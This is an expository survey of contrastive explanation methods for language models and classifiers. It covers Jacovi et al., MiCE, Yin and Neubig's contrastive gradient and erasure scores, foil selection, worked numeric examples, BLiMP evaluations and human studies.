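Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, built a contrastive method for text classifiers. Their example is the biography of a Dr Ismaili, who works at a medical centre and specialises in oral and maxillofacial surgery. Suppose a classifier labels him a dentist. The mention of a medical centre helps explain why it did not choose "accountant", but surgeons work in medical centres too. The word "Oral" is more useful for explaining why it chose "dentist"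 rather than "surgeon".

The method starts from the classifier's last layer. By then the network has turned the text into a list of numbers $h$, and it computes the logit of each class by multiplying $h$ by that class's own list of weights, $w$. For a fact $y^*$ and a foil $y'$, Jacovi and colleagues subtract one set of weights from the other and keep only the part of $h$ that lies along the resulting direction:

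$$u = w_{y^*} - w_{y'}, \qquad C(h) = \frac{u\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}u}\,h$$

This operation is a projection. It discards everything in $h$ that supports both classes equally, and it leaves the difference between their logits unchanged.

Suppose $h$ has only two numbers, 3 for medical vocabulary and 1 for signs of a private practice. Let the weights be (2, 1) for "dentist", (2, −1) for "surgeon" and (−1, 1) for "accountant". The logits are then 7, 5 and −2. With "surgeon" as the foil, $u$ is (0, 2), and the projection turns (3, 1) into (0, 1). This removes the medical vocabulary, which has the same weight for both professions. With "accountant" as the foil, $u$ is (3, 0) and the projection gives (3, 0), so only the medical vocabulary remains.

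To find out which features of the text matter for the contrast, Jacovi and colleagues remove a feature and run the classifier again. If the feature is a word, they replace it with a mask token, which their model, RoBERTa, had often seen in training. If it is a broader concept such as gender, they remove from $h$ every direction from which a linear classifier could predict it. Then they compare the class probabilities before the removal, $p$, with those after it, $q$:

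$$\delta = \frac{p_{y^*}}{p_{y^*} + p_{y'}} - \frac{q_{y^*}}{q_{y^*} + q_{y'}}$$

If the probability of "dentist" falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while that of "surgeon" rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the share of their combined probability that belongs to "dentist" falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so $\delta$ is 0.25. Each share depends only on the difference between the two logits, so the other classes do not affect $\delta$, and applying the projection as well would not change it.

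Jacovi and colleagues first checked the method on a task with a planted clue. The classifier had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In one version, they began the second sentence with "Indeed," in every entailment example and with "Though," in all the others. The method should pick out the added word whenever entailment is the fact or the foil, and some other word when the fact and foil are the other two classes. It did so in 98.45 per cent of a sample of 1,000 examples, and in 96.9 and 96.1 per cent when they marked each of the other two classes instead.

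On the ordinary version of the task, they examined a known shortcut, predicting entailment when the first sentence contains all the main words of the second. Removing this information gave a $\delta$ of 0.433 with "neutral" as the foil, but only 0.006 with "contradiction". The classifier used the overlap to decide between entailment and neutral but hardly at all to rule out contradiction, a difference that a single importance score for overlap would not show.

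They also studied a classifier that assigned biographies to 27 professions. In the data, 9 per cent of paralegals and 62 per cent of attorneys were men. Removing gender from $h$ had its largest effect on the choice of "paralegal" over "attorney", with a $\delta$ of 0.804, followed by "professor" over "teacher", with 0.225. Masking only names and pronouns had a much smaller effect, but the pattern was similar. It reduced the share of "paralegal" against "attorney" by 10.5 percentage points on average, and against "composer" by 0.02. The effects may differ in size because other words also indicate gender, or because removing gender from $h$ also removes related information.

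These results concern classifiers, and Jacovi and colleagues did not test whether readers understood the contrastive explanations better. When they explained individual errors with and without a foil, the explanation without a foil usually matched one of the contrastive explanations. They suggest that an ordinary explanation may also contrast the prediction with a foil, but one the reader never sees.

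### Edits that change a label

MiCE, the method of Ross and colleagues, rewrites the text until the classifier chooses the foil. One of their examples is the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", with the answer "the drawer". If the foil is "on the bed", deleting "not" would be enough. If it is "in the laundry hamper", the edit would change "clean" to "dirty".

MiCE needs a second model, the editor, to write the changes. Ross and colleagues trained T5 as the editor by hiding 20 to 55 per cent of the tokens in a text, choosing those with the highest gradient norms. The editor learned to restore the hidden tokens from the rest of the text and the label.

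They then give the editor a partly hidden text with the foil as its label, so that it fills the gaps with words suited to the foil. They use a binary search to look for the smallest share of the text they can hide and still change the prediction. The editor writes 15 versions for each share tried, and the three versions that give the foil the highest probability go on to the next round. Editing stops once the classifier predicts the foil, or after three rounds.

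Ross and colleagues used the classifier's second most probable label as the foil. The table shows their results when they trained the editor on the classifier's own predictions.

| Dataset | Task | Possible answers | Predictions changed to the foil | Average size of edit, relative to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Opinion of a film review | 2 | 100% | 17.3% |
| Newsgroups | Topic of a message | 6 | 99.2% | 26.1% |
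| RACE | Reading comprehension | 4 | 91.5% | 33.1% |

The edited texts were about as predictable to a separate language model as the originals, so MiCE was not getting its results by producing gibberish. When Ross and colleagues hid tokens at random instead of using gradients to choose them, the average edit to a film review grew from 17.3 to 25.7 per cent of its length.

In a comparison on 76 film reviews, human edits averaged 14.9 per cent of a review's length and MiCE edits 17.9 per cent. MiCE changed only about 30 per cent of the tokens that people had changed. This is not necessarily a fault in MiCE, because the people were changing the opinion in the review, while MiCE only had to change the classifier's prediction.

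When MiCE changed the rating in one film review from "7/10" to "4/10", the classifier switched its prediction to "negative", although the text was still full of praise. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 reviews in which an edit of at most 5 per cent had changed the prediction. MiCE had removed high ratings unusually often to get a negative prediction, and low ratings to get a positive one. The classifier had evidently learned to rely on the rating, sometimes more than on the rest of the review.

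MiCE is slow, taking about 15 seconds for an average film review. It also doesn't guarantee the smallest edit, so part of an edit might have been enough to change the prediction.

### Choosing a foil from two labels or from a whole vocabulary

A film-review classifier has two labels, so the label it did not choose is the only possible foil. A classifier with 27 professions has 26 possible foils for each prediction and 702 ordered pairs of labels, and Jacovi and colleagues could rank every pair. When a classifier is wrong, the correct label is an obvious foil, and both teams used it to investigate errors.

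With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 49,999 possible foils for every token the model writes, and about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of target and foil. Most pairs would make pointless questions, such as why GPT-2 wrote "barking" instead of a semicolon. The second most probable token can also be a poor choice of foil, because it may be a near-synonym of the target or the first piece of a longer word. Yin and Neubig also warn that counterfactual methods may become impractical with long inputs and so many foils, and MiCE would have to repeat its search for each foil.

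According to Miller, Lipton held that a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. This does little to narrow the choice of foil for a language model, because every token in the vocabulary has the same history, the text so far. The choice therefore depends on what the analyst wants to know, and GPT-2's probabilities do not determine that. For example, "bark" is a useful foil for a question about grammar and "crying" for one about meaning.

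## 2022: subtracting the evidence for the alternative

After choosing a target word and a foil, the analyst subtracts the model's output for the foil from its output for the target. In a paper presented in December 2022, Yin and Neubig applied each of three methods (gradient norm, gradient × input and erasure) to this difference.

### Three contrastive scores

Let $y_t$ be the target and $y_f$ the foil. Both gradient methods start from the gradient of the difference:

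$$g^{*}(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid X) - q(y_f \mid X)\big)$$

The contrastive gradient norm adds up the absolute values of its entries, and contrastive gradient × input multiplies it by the token's embedding:

$$S^{*}_{GN}(x_i) = \lVert g^{*}(x_i) \rVert_1, \qquad S^{*}_{GI}(x_i) = g^{*}(x_i) \cdot x_i$$

Contrastive erasure removes the token and compares how far the two outputs fall:

$$S^{*}_{E}(x_i) = \big(q(y_t \mid X) - q(y_t \mid X_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y_f \mid X) - q(y_f \mid X_{\neg i})\big)$$

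Yin and Neubig describe a high score as a sign that the token makes the target more likely and the foil less likely. That is slightly too strong, because a token that raises both outputs also gets a positive score if it raises the target's output more than the foil's.

The erasure formula is the target's ordinary score minus the foil's. The same holds for gradient × input, since the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. Swapping target and foil therefore changes the sign of every score but not its size.

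The subtraction also affects how much compute each method needs. For one foil, erasure needs more than gradient × input, but each erasure run returns the logits of the whole vocabulary, so the same runs give the scores against every possible foil. Gradient × input needs another backward pass for each new foil, so it can be slower than erasure when the prompt is short and there are hundreds of foils.

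The contrastive gradient norm subtracts the foil's gradient from the target's before taking the norm, which can give a different result from subtracting the two norms. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the target and (1, 2) for the foil. Each gradient has an L1 norm of 3, so subtracting the norms gives 0, as if the token had no effect on the choice. Subtracting the gradients first gives (1, −1), which has a norm of 2. Like the ordinary norm, the contrastive norm has no sign, so it can show that a token matters to the choice but not which word the token makes more likely.

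For a single output, the analyst has to decide whether to explain a logit or a log-probability, and Nguyen's measurements showed that this can change the ranking of the tokens. For a contrast, the decision makes no difference. A log-probability is the logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, and the denominator is the same for both words:

$$\log p_t - \log p_f = z_t - z_f$$

### The dog, the verb and the preposition

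The following numbers are invented. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, and three of the words in "Can you stop the dog from" each add a fixed amount to every logit, while the other three add nothing.

| Input word | barking | crying | walking | bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 3 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| dog | 2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| stop | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Logit (sum) | 6 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Probability | 70.8% | 15.8% | 12.9% | 0.5% |

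When the logits are plain sums, gradient × input and erasure agree, and a word's score for a logit is the number in the table. The scores for "barking" are 3 for "from", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "stop". "From" comes first, as it did when Yin and Neubig applied gradient × input to GPT-2, although it supports "crying" and "walking" just as much. Subtracting the foil's column removes the shared support:

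| Input word | instead of "crying" | instead of "walking" | instead of "bark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| from | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| dog | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| stop | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Logit difference | 1.5 | 1.7 | 5 |

Only "dog" explains the preference for "barking" over "crying". Its score of 1.5 means that it makes "barking" $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times as probable as "crying". Nearly all of the preference over "walking" is due to "stop", and all of the preference over "bark" is due to "from". Yin and Neubig's explanations of GPT-2 also highlight "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking". Yin and Neubig suggest that people seldom describe a dog as crying, and that "stop" favours a verb with negative connotations.

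A contrastive score combines evidence for the target with evidence against the foil, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The 5 for "from" combines 3 points added to "barking" with 2 taken away from "bark". The analyst has to look at the two ordinary scores to separate them.

### What a log-probability already compares

Recall that the gradient of a log-probability averages the comparisons with every alternative, weighted by their probabilities. Since the probabilities sum to 1, this is the same as the gradient of the target's logit minus the weighted average of all the logit gradients:

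$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_{v} p_v \nabla z_v$$

*ECSEL* (2026), a paper on a classifier built from explicit equations, concludes that a feature raises the probability of a class only if it adds more to that class's score than to the weighted average score of all classes. "From" adds 3 to the score of "barking" but barely raises its probability, because it also adds 2.98 to the average, since words ending in "-ing" have almost all the probability.

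Gradient × input on the log-probability of "barking" therefore gives "from" only 0.02, against 0.26 for "dog" and 0.19 for "stop", although "from" ranked first when we used the single logit. The score of 0.02 understates the effect of "from". If we erase "from", the logits become 3, 1.5, 1.3 and 3, and "barking" and "bark" tie at 41.6 per cent. The log-probability of "barking" falls by 0.53, more than when we erase "dog" (0.46) or "stop" (0.37).

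The two results differ because of saturation, the same fault that led Sundararajan and colleagues to design Integrated Gradients. The comparison with "bark" is weighted by the probability of "bark", which is only 0.005 because "from" is in the sentence. Weakening "from" a little would hardly raise that probability, so the gradient is close to zero. If we fade "from" out completely, the slope rises from 0.02 to 2.08 and averages 0.53.

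| What the analyst explains, and how | from | dog | stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, by gradient × input or erasure | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Log-probability, by gradient × input | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Log-probability, by erasure | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Log-probability, by Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Log-odds, by gradient × input | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Confidence in the target shrinks the gradient too. If "barking" had a probability of 99.9 per cent, the weights of all its rivals would add up to 0.001, and every score would be tiny. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes this problem in the search for influential training examples, where a confidently predicted token contributes almost no gradient even if it states the fact the researchers want to trace. The paper tries the log-odds instead, $\log\,[p/(1-p)]$, which compare the target with everything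 else combined. This divides each score by the rivals' total probability, here 0.29, which restores the scale but does not change the order, so "from" still comes last. In this example, the contrast with "bark" gives "from" its 5 points however improbable "bark" becomes. In a real network, a logit difference can also saturate, because the layers below it are not linear.

Image researchers had already noticed that scores for a single class often don't distinguish it from other classes. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a picture of a zebra and an elephant. The ordinary maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were the same and marked both animals, while a contrastive version marked only the animal that belonged to the class.

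Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, subtracted a weighted average of the other classes' scores from the target class's score, with weights proportional to the other classes' probabilities. They proved that for gradient methods this is equivalent to explaining the softmax probability directly. In one example, the classifier mistook a black-footed albatross for a northern fulmar and gave "albatross" a probability of 0.22. They blurred the parts of the picture that a heatmap marked as evidence against "albatross", which should have raised that probability. It fell to 0.01 when they used an ordinary heatmap based on the logit, but rose to 0.84 when they used the weighted contrast.

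The difference also appears in their averages. On a set of bird photographs, they kept only the areas that supported the second most probable species and blurred the rest. That species' share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.41 with ordinary heatmaps and to 0.78 with weighted ones. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment with their own code and got 0.46 and 0.76. They could not reproduce the look of the published heatmaps and found an error in one of the equations, but the main results held. These results are all from classifiers with at most 1,000 classes. The test also favors the weighted heatmaps because it measures changes in probability, which is what those heatmaps explain.

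### Adding the same amount to every logit

Suppose "Can" added 4 points to each of the four logits in the example. The probabilities and the differences between logits would not change, so "Can" would have no effect on what the model writes. But it would now have the highest score for the logit of "barking", ahead of "from".

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) added the same amount to every logit of a real image classifier, computing that amount from the top left corner of the network's last pooling layer. This could not change the classifier's predictions, but heatmaps based on a logit now highlighted the top left corner, whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change. Lerma and Lucas present this mainly as a possible attack, but add that it might happen by accident, because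 the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not penalize such a shift.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that the logit of the token GPT-2 predicts is around −100. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides that logit among the input tokens, so their scores add up to about −100 and mostly reflect an arbitrary offset in GPT-2's logits. The paper instead uses a logit difference where there is a natural foil, and otherwise subtracts the average logit of the whole vocabulary.

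Subtracting the average removes the shift, but it gives an absurd alternative as much weight as a plausible one. In the example, it leaves "from" with 1.25 points, "dog" with 0.43 and "stop" with 0.38, so "from" again ranks first. Wang and Wang tried a similar average over 200 bird species and got heatmaps almost identical to the ordinary ones.

The argument about shifts assumes that the logits go straight into the softmax. Some models first squeeze them into a limited range with a function such as tanh, and *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out that a shift before this step does change the probabilities. For these models, the analyst should subtract the function's outputs, because their difference equals the log-ratio of the probabilities.

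### Two texts to score in translation

For translation, Yin and Neubig extend their formulas by giving a score to every token in both the source sentence and the generated prefix. If $X^e$ is the source and $X^d$ the prefix, the gradients are

$$g^{*}(x^e_i) = \nabla_{x^e_i}\big(q(y_t \mid X^e, X^d) - q(y_f \mid X^e, X^d)\big)$$

$$g^{*}(x^d_i) = \nabla_{x^d_i}\big(q(y_t \mid X^e, X^d) - q(y_f \mid X^e, X^d)\big)$$

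The gradient norm and gradient × input follow as before. For erasure, the analyst blanks a token in one text and leaves the other text whole. For a token in the prefix, this gives

$$S^{*}_{E}(x^d_i) = \big(q(y_t \mid X^e, X^d) - q(y_t \mid X^e, X^d_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y_f \mid X^e, X^d) - q(y_f \mid X^e, X^d_{\neg i})\big)$$

(The published version of this last formula has a misprint that makes the foil's half cancel out.)

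In one example, a system is translating "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today" and has produced "J'ai commandé un nouveau vase et". The next word is "il", the masculine pronoun, because "vase" is masculine in French. In the ordinary explanation, the English word "vase" influences the choice of "il". With the feminine "elle" as the foil, the French words "nouveau vase" also receive high scores. That makes sense, since "nouveau" is a masculine form and the English sentence has no grammatical gender.

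In another example, the system translates "your" in "You cannot bring your dog here". French has a polite form, "votre", and a familiar one, "ton". The ordinary explanation of "votre" highlights only English words, which don't show which form to use. The contrastive explanation, with "ton" as the foil, also highlights "Vous" and "pouvez" at the start of the translation, where the system had already chosen the polite form. Yin and Neubig give five such examples, all using gradient × input and the same translation model. They picked each one to show a known kind of ambiguity and did not measure how often the method finds the right words in translation.

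### Choosing the foil

"Elle" is an easy foil to choose for "il", because French has only one other singular pronoun of that type. For a grammatical rule, a minimal pair supplies the foil. "Katherine can't help herself" becomes wrong if the last word is "himself", and a reader knows in advance that "Katherine" should determine which pronoun is correct. Yin and Neubig used such pairs from BLiMP, a collection of English sentences for testing grammar, to measure whether contrastive scores identify the right evidence. The drawback is that someone must already know the rule and write the pair.

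For a study with human participants, they also looked for pairs of words that GPT-2 confuses. They added up the probability GPT-2 gave to word $b$ wherever word $a$ was the real next word in a collection of Wikipedia articles, then did the same with the words reversed. The smaller of the two totals, divided by the number of sentences, was the pair's confusion score. Using the smaller total keeps out pairs like "the" and "grape", because a model may wrongly expect "the" in many places but seldom expects "grape" where the real word is "the". The pairs they chose included "wine" and "grape", "white" and "blue", and "son" and "brother".

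The runner-up, meaning the most probable token other than the target, needs no such preparation, but the analyst has to choose it once and keep it. In the worked example the runner-up is "crying", and "barking" leads by 1.5. After we erase "from", the strongest rival is "bark", and the lead is 0. If we measured against whichever rival is strongest at the time, "from" would score 1.5, although it does nothing for "barking" over "crying". For this reason, *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), which compares the correct answer to a question with its highest-scoring rival, fixes both tokens before altering the model. The runner-up also covers only one comparison, so using "crying" as the only foil would not show that "stop" matters.

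When a model makes a mistake, the most useful foil is usually the word it should have written. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned this into a procedure for models answering standard test questions. They first use four other language models and human checkers to locate the token at which the answer goes wrong. From the ten most probable tokens at that point, they take the highest-ranked one that leads to a correct answer when it replaces the error. If none does, they consult a larger model of the same family, and if that fails, they choose by hand. They also require a logit difference of more than 1, because rounding can produce differences of up to about 0.5.

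These rules left usable pairs for 17 per cent of the errors on one test, 41 per cent on another, and about 20 per cent on two more. On three of the four tests, most of the excluded errors were dropped because no foil met the conditions. Many mistakes apparently can't be corrected with a single word. Tan and colleagues then tried three other foils for each of 12 errors, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. They take this as a sign that the exact foil matters little. But 12 errors is a small sample, and foils that would all plausibly correct the same error probably depend on much the same evidence, unlike "crying" and "bark".

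An analyst who doesn't want to depend on one foil can use a group of them. Wang and Wang note that their weighted contrast works for any subset of the classes. In terms of logits, the comparison of a target with a group $G$ is

$$\log \frac{p_t}{\sum_{f \in G} p_f} = z_t - \log \sum_{f \in G} e^{z_f}$$

This is the ordinary logit difference when $G$ contains one word, and the log-odds when it contains the whole remaining vocabulary. If $G$ contains "crying" and "walking", gradient × input gives scores of 0 to "from", 0.91 to "dog" and 0.68 to "stop". Because the target and both alternatives end in "-ing", these scores explain only the choice of meaning, not grammar.

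Groups also help with synonyms. Suppose the vocabulary had a fifth word, "yapping", with the same support as "barking" except for 1.9 points from "dog" instead of 2. It would be the runner-up, and contrasting "barking" with it would give "dog" 0.1 and the other words nothing, which is correct but of little use. In the explanation of the log-probability, the score of "dog" would also fall from 0.26 to 0.20 and that of "stop" from 0.19 to 0.12, because much of the weight would go to comparing two words for the same noise. Putting both words on the target's side of the fraction avoids this. The same applies to spelling variants. When Yin and Neubig grouped the foils for "black" by the evidence they required, one group contained "Black" and "BLACK" along with "white" and "red".

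Words that the tokenizer splits into pieces are harder to contrast. The foils include "doesn" and "isn", the first pieces of "doesn't" and "isn't", which are clear enough. But if "Expl" can continue as "anation" or "osion", its probability covers both "Explanation" and "Explosion", and so does any contrast with it. To compare two whole words, the analyst must add the log-probabilities of each word's pieces. After the first piece that differs, the model's input has a different prefix for each word, so the two logits come from separate runs.

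Sometimes comparing only the first token of each alternative is enough. One error in Tan and colleagues' collection is in a short program that should list the even digits between $a$ and $b$, whichever is larger. The model began the range with "(a" instead of "(min", the start of an instruction to take the smaller number. Neither token means much alone, but a program that starts counting at $a$ fails whenever $a$ is larger.

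## From 2022: do contrastive scores find better evidence, and do they help people?

Yin and Neubig used BLiMP pairs such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself" to test whether contrastive scores find the deciding word more often than ordinary scores do. They also tested whether contrastive scores help people guess what GPT-2 will write.

### The grammar test

BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each covering one rule of English grammar. Yin and Neubig chose 12 of these sets, though they list results for only 11, and wrote rules that mark the deciding word automatically. These rules mark every earlier word that refers to the same person as a pronoun, the subject of a verb, and the determiner before a noun, such as "this" or "those". They rely on parsing software, which sometimes makes mistakes.

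They grade an attribution method by its mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average across sentences of one divided by the rank of the highest-ranked marked word. If that word ranks first, second and fourth in three sentences, the MRR is (1 + ½ + ¼)/3, or 0.58.

Random scores reach an average MRR of 0.58 on GPT-2 and 0.59 on GPT-Neo because the sentences are short. On GPT-2, contrast raised the average MRR of gradient × input from 0.58 to 0.64 and that of erasure from 0.61 to 0.65. On GPT-Neo, it raised gradient × input from 0.57 to 0.59 and erasure from 0.64 to 0.71. The gradient norm's average rose by only 0.03 on one model and 0.02 on the other. The table shows the results for GPT-2, with distance measured in tokens from the deciding word to the target.

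| Example | Distance | Random scores | Gradient × input | Contrastive gradient × input | Erasure | Contrastive erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| that … store | 1.00 | 0.449 | 0.983 | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.363 |
| this mouse | 1.00 | 0.437 | 0.984 | 0.507 | 0.628 | 0.352 |
| goose isn't | 1.11 | 0.760 | 0.912 | 0.864 | 0.617 | 0.673 |
| Jeffrey hasn't | 1.13 | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.889 | 0.718 | 0.836 |
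| those lucky guys | 2.05 | 0.406 | 0.354 | 0.482 | 0.583 | 0.680 |
| this upset child | 2.07 | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.448 | 0.586 | 0.686 |
| teenagers … themselves | 2.90 | 0.741 | 0.497 | 0.860 | 0.728 | 0.951 |
| Katherine … herself | 2.94 | 0.718 | 0.468 | 0.791 | 0.764 | 0.964 |
| Even … often | 3.19 | 0.604 | 0.463 | 0.759 | 0.556 | 0.684 |
| respected … waitresses | 3.27 | 0.378 | 0.233 | 0.412 | 0.362 | 0.500 |
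| sketch of lights doesn't | 3.94 | 0.494 | 0.369 | 0.631 | 0.434 | 0.502 |

In the seven sets where the deciding word is on average two or more tokens from the target, contrast improved both methods and the gradient norm. In the other four, where the deciding word usually comes right before the target, contrast made gradient × input worse.

Ordinary gradient × input favours GPT-2's last token whether or not it is the deciding word, so part of that fall is not a real loss. But a contrastive method should also rank "this" first when explaining why GPT-2 preferred "mouse" to "mice", and it often did not. Contrastive erasure did worse than random scores in both sets with a distance of 1.00. On GPT-Neo it reached 0.811 and 0.755 in the same sets, so the problem may lie in how GPT-2 uses determiners.

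Yin and Neubig also calculated how closely the gain from contrast follows distance. On GPT-2, the correlations were 0.84 for gradient × input, 0.73 for the gradient norm and 0.62 for erasure. On GPT-Neo, they were 0.56, 0.41 and −0.51. With only 11 sets, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, and none of the GPT-Neo correlations does. This is unsurprising for gradient × input, because it did not favour the last word on GPT-Neo and contrast therefore had no such bias to remove. Contrast made gradient × input worse in eight sets on GPT-Neo, and its average rose only because of large gains in two others. Contrast improved erasure more consistently, in nine sets on each model.

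One of the rules for marking evidence is doubtful. "Even these trucks have often slowed" is grammatical, and "Even these trucks have ever slowed" is not. The rule marks "Even" as the evidence, but both sentences begin with it. "Ever" is wrong because no word like "not" comes before it, and input attribution can't score a missing word. In this set, contrast lowered erasure's MRR on GPT-Neo from 0.960 to 0.556, but that drop may not be a fault of the contrastive method.

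The marked words are the ones a grammarian would choose, so the test measures plausibility. In the published version of their paper, Yin and Neubig report separate results for sentences where GPT-2 gave the grammatical word a higher probability than the ungrammatical one and sentences where it did not. When GPT-2 was right, contrast improved the average for all three methods. When it was wrong, the results were mixed, and erasure had an MRR of 0.55 with or without contrast. A low score is harder to interpret here. If GPT-2 gave "himself" the higher probability after "Katherine", the name did not determine the choice, and a faithful explanation might well rank another word first.

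The test also suits contrastive methods because the question for every pair is contrastive. An ordinary score for "mouse" reflects both why Phillip was lifting a mouse and not a box and why the noun is singular, so a low rank for "this" may be a correct answer to that broader question.

### Ten students and 4,000 guesses

For the user study, Yin and Neubig recruited ten graduate students in machine learning. Participants saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and had to say which one GPT-2 had predicted. Ten of the 20 word pairs, such as "is" and "are", came from BLiMP, and the other ten, such as "wine" and "grape", were pairs that GPT-2 confuses. Each participant worked on ten pairs, with 40 sentences per pair, and for each pair saw one randomly chosen type of explanation or none. GPT-2 was right in half of the sentences, so always choosing the correct word would have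 scored 50 per cent. The study left out the gradient norm as an explanation because it has no sign.

| Explanation | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Participants found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
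| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The percentages fit 800 answers per row. Contrast therefore added 13 correct answers for gradient × input and 12 for erasure.

The raw difference between the 1,600 answers given with contrastive explanations and the 1,600 given with ordinary ones is 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, so it could easily be due to chance. Yin and Neubig used a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences in skill between participants and in difficulty between word pairs. They estimated an effect of 0.015 with a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold for significance.

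The same type of model finds the gain in different cases from the table. In the table, contrast helped mainly when GPT-2 was wrong, by 2.5 points for gradient × input and 5 for erasure. In the mixed-effects results, it helped when GPT-2 was right (0.026, p = 0.005) and made no significant difference when GPT-2 was wrong (−0.010, p = 0.46). The adjustment might account for this, because each type of explanation went to only about 20 combinations of participant and word pair. But if the adjustment can move the gain from one half of the data to the other, the overall effect is not very reliable.

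The participants' task was also easier than that of someone reading GPT-2's output. They saw both words, and the contrastive explanations addressed the choice between them. A reader who sees only "barking" has to think of "crying" first. The study doesn't show whether contrastive explanations would help with an open question, such as which word GPT-2 will write next.

Participants also saw the explanation of the prediction they had to guess. Hase and Bansal had advised against this for some methods, because an explanation can reveal the answer. Yin and Neubig think this is less of a concern with highlighted words, and they wanted to know whether an explanation helps with the sentence it explains. They did not test whether participants had learned to predict GPT-2 on new sentences without explanations.

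The largest difference was in the ratings. Participants found ordinary erasure useful 46.5 per cent of the time and contrastive erasure 64.9 per cent. Hase and Bansal had found that ratings don't predict which explanations help, but here the ratings were somewhat related to accuracy. Participants guessed correctly 70.5 per cent of the time when they found contrastive erasure useful and 53.7 per cent when they did not. They may have recognised the good explanations, or given better ratings on easier sentences. Most errors came from sentences in which no word favoured either answer, and accuracy was lowest for the pairs "son" and "brother", "fast" and "super", and "black" and "green".

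### When people mark the words themselves

Much of the case for contrastive explanations rests on the claim that people explain things by contrast. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) tested this for text classification by having people mark the words that justify a label in 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. In one version of the task, annotators marked the words that showed why the person was described as, say, a surgeon, and in the other, why as a surgeon rather than a physician. Three people annotated each biography in each version.

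Annotators marked four words on average when given a foil and eight without one. One biography describes a surgeon who earned a "medical degree" and then trained in facial plastic and reconstructive surgery, "otherwise known as Otolaryngology". Annotators marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" only when the question had no foil. A medical degree distinguishes a surgeon from a lawyer but not from a physician. Without a foil, the annotators may have had a broader contrast in mind, as van Fraassen would expect, though the two versions of the task had somewhat different guidelines.

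Eberle and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people do not necessarily explain by contrast. For each profession, annotations made with a foil agreed with those made without one about as well as annotators agreed within a single version. Cohen's kappa between the versions ranged from 0.40 to 0.73. But kappa can be fairly high even when annotators drop half the words. If they mark eight words of a 60-word biography without a foil and four of those eight with one, kappa is 0.63. So people may choose from the same evidence in both versions but be more selective when they know the foil.

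The team also compared contrastive and ordinary explanations of three models (RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5), each in three sizes. For a RoBERTa model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the two kinds of explanation selected almost the same words (kappa 0.99). Eberle and colleagues suggest that with only two classes, layer-wise relevance propagation already compares one with the other.

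The way a classifier learns supports this. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for a positive review, the gradient of the training loss is −0.3 for the logit of "positive" and +0.3 for that of "negative". Training always pushes the two logits in opposite directions by the same amount. If the weights of the last layer start near zero, they end up as near mirror images, so that

$$z_{\text{neg}} \approx -z_{\text{pos}}, \qquad z_{\text{pos}} - z_{\text{neg}} \approx 2\,z_{\text{pos}}$$

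For gradient × input, the contrastive scores are then about twice the ordinary ones, and the ranking stays the same.

With five classes, the pushes still add up to zero, and the logits roughly do too. Each logit is therefore about four-fifths of the difference between it and the average of the other four. So an ordinary explanation of "surgeon" already contrasts it with the average of the other professions, but not with "physician" in particular. The correlations Eberle and colleagues found between the two kinds of scores partly fit this account.

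| Model | Five medical professions | Eight classes of animals |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

RoBERTa and GPT-2 had a new last layer with one logit per class. T5 writes the label as text, using logits for its whole vocabulary, so nothing forces the logits of the five professions to balance. This may explain why T5's correlations are the lowest on the biographies, but it doesn't explain why GPT-2's are lower than RoBERTa's.

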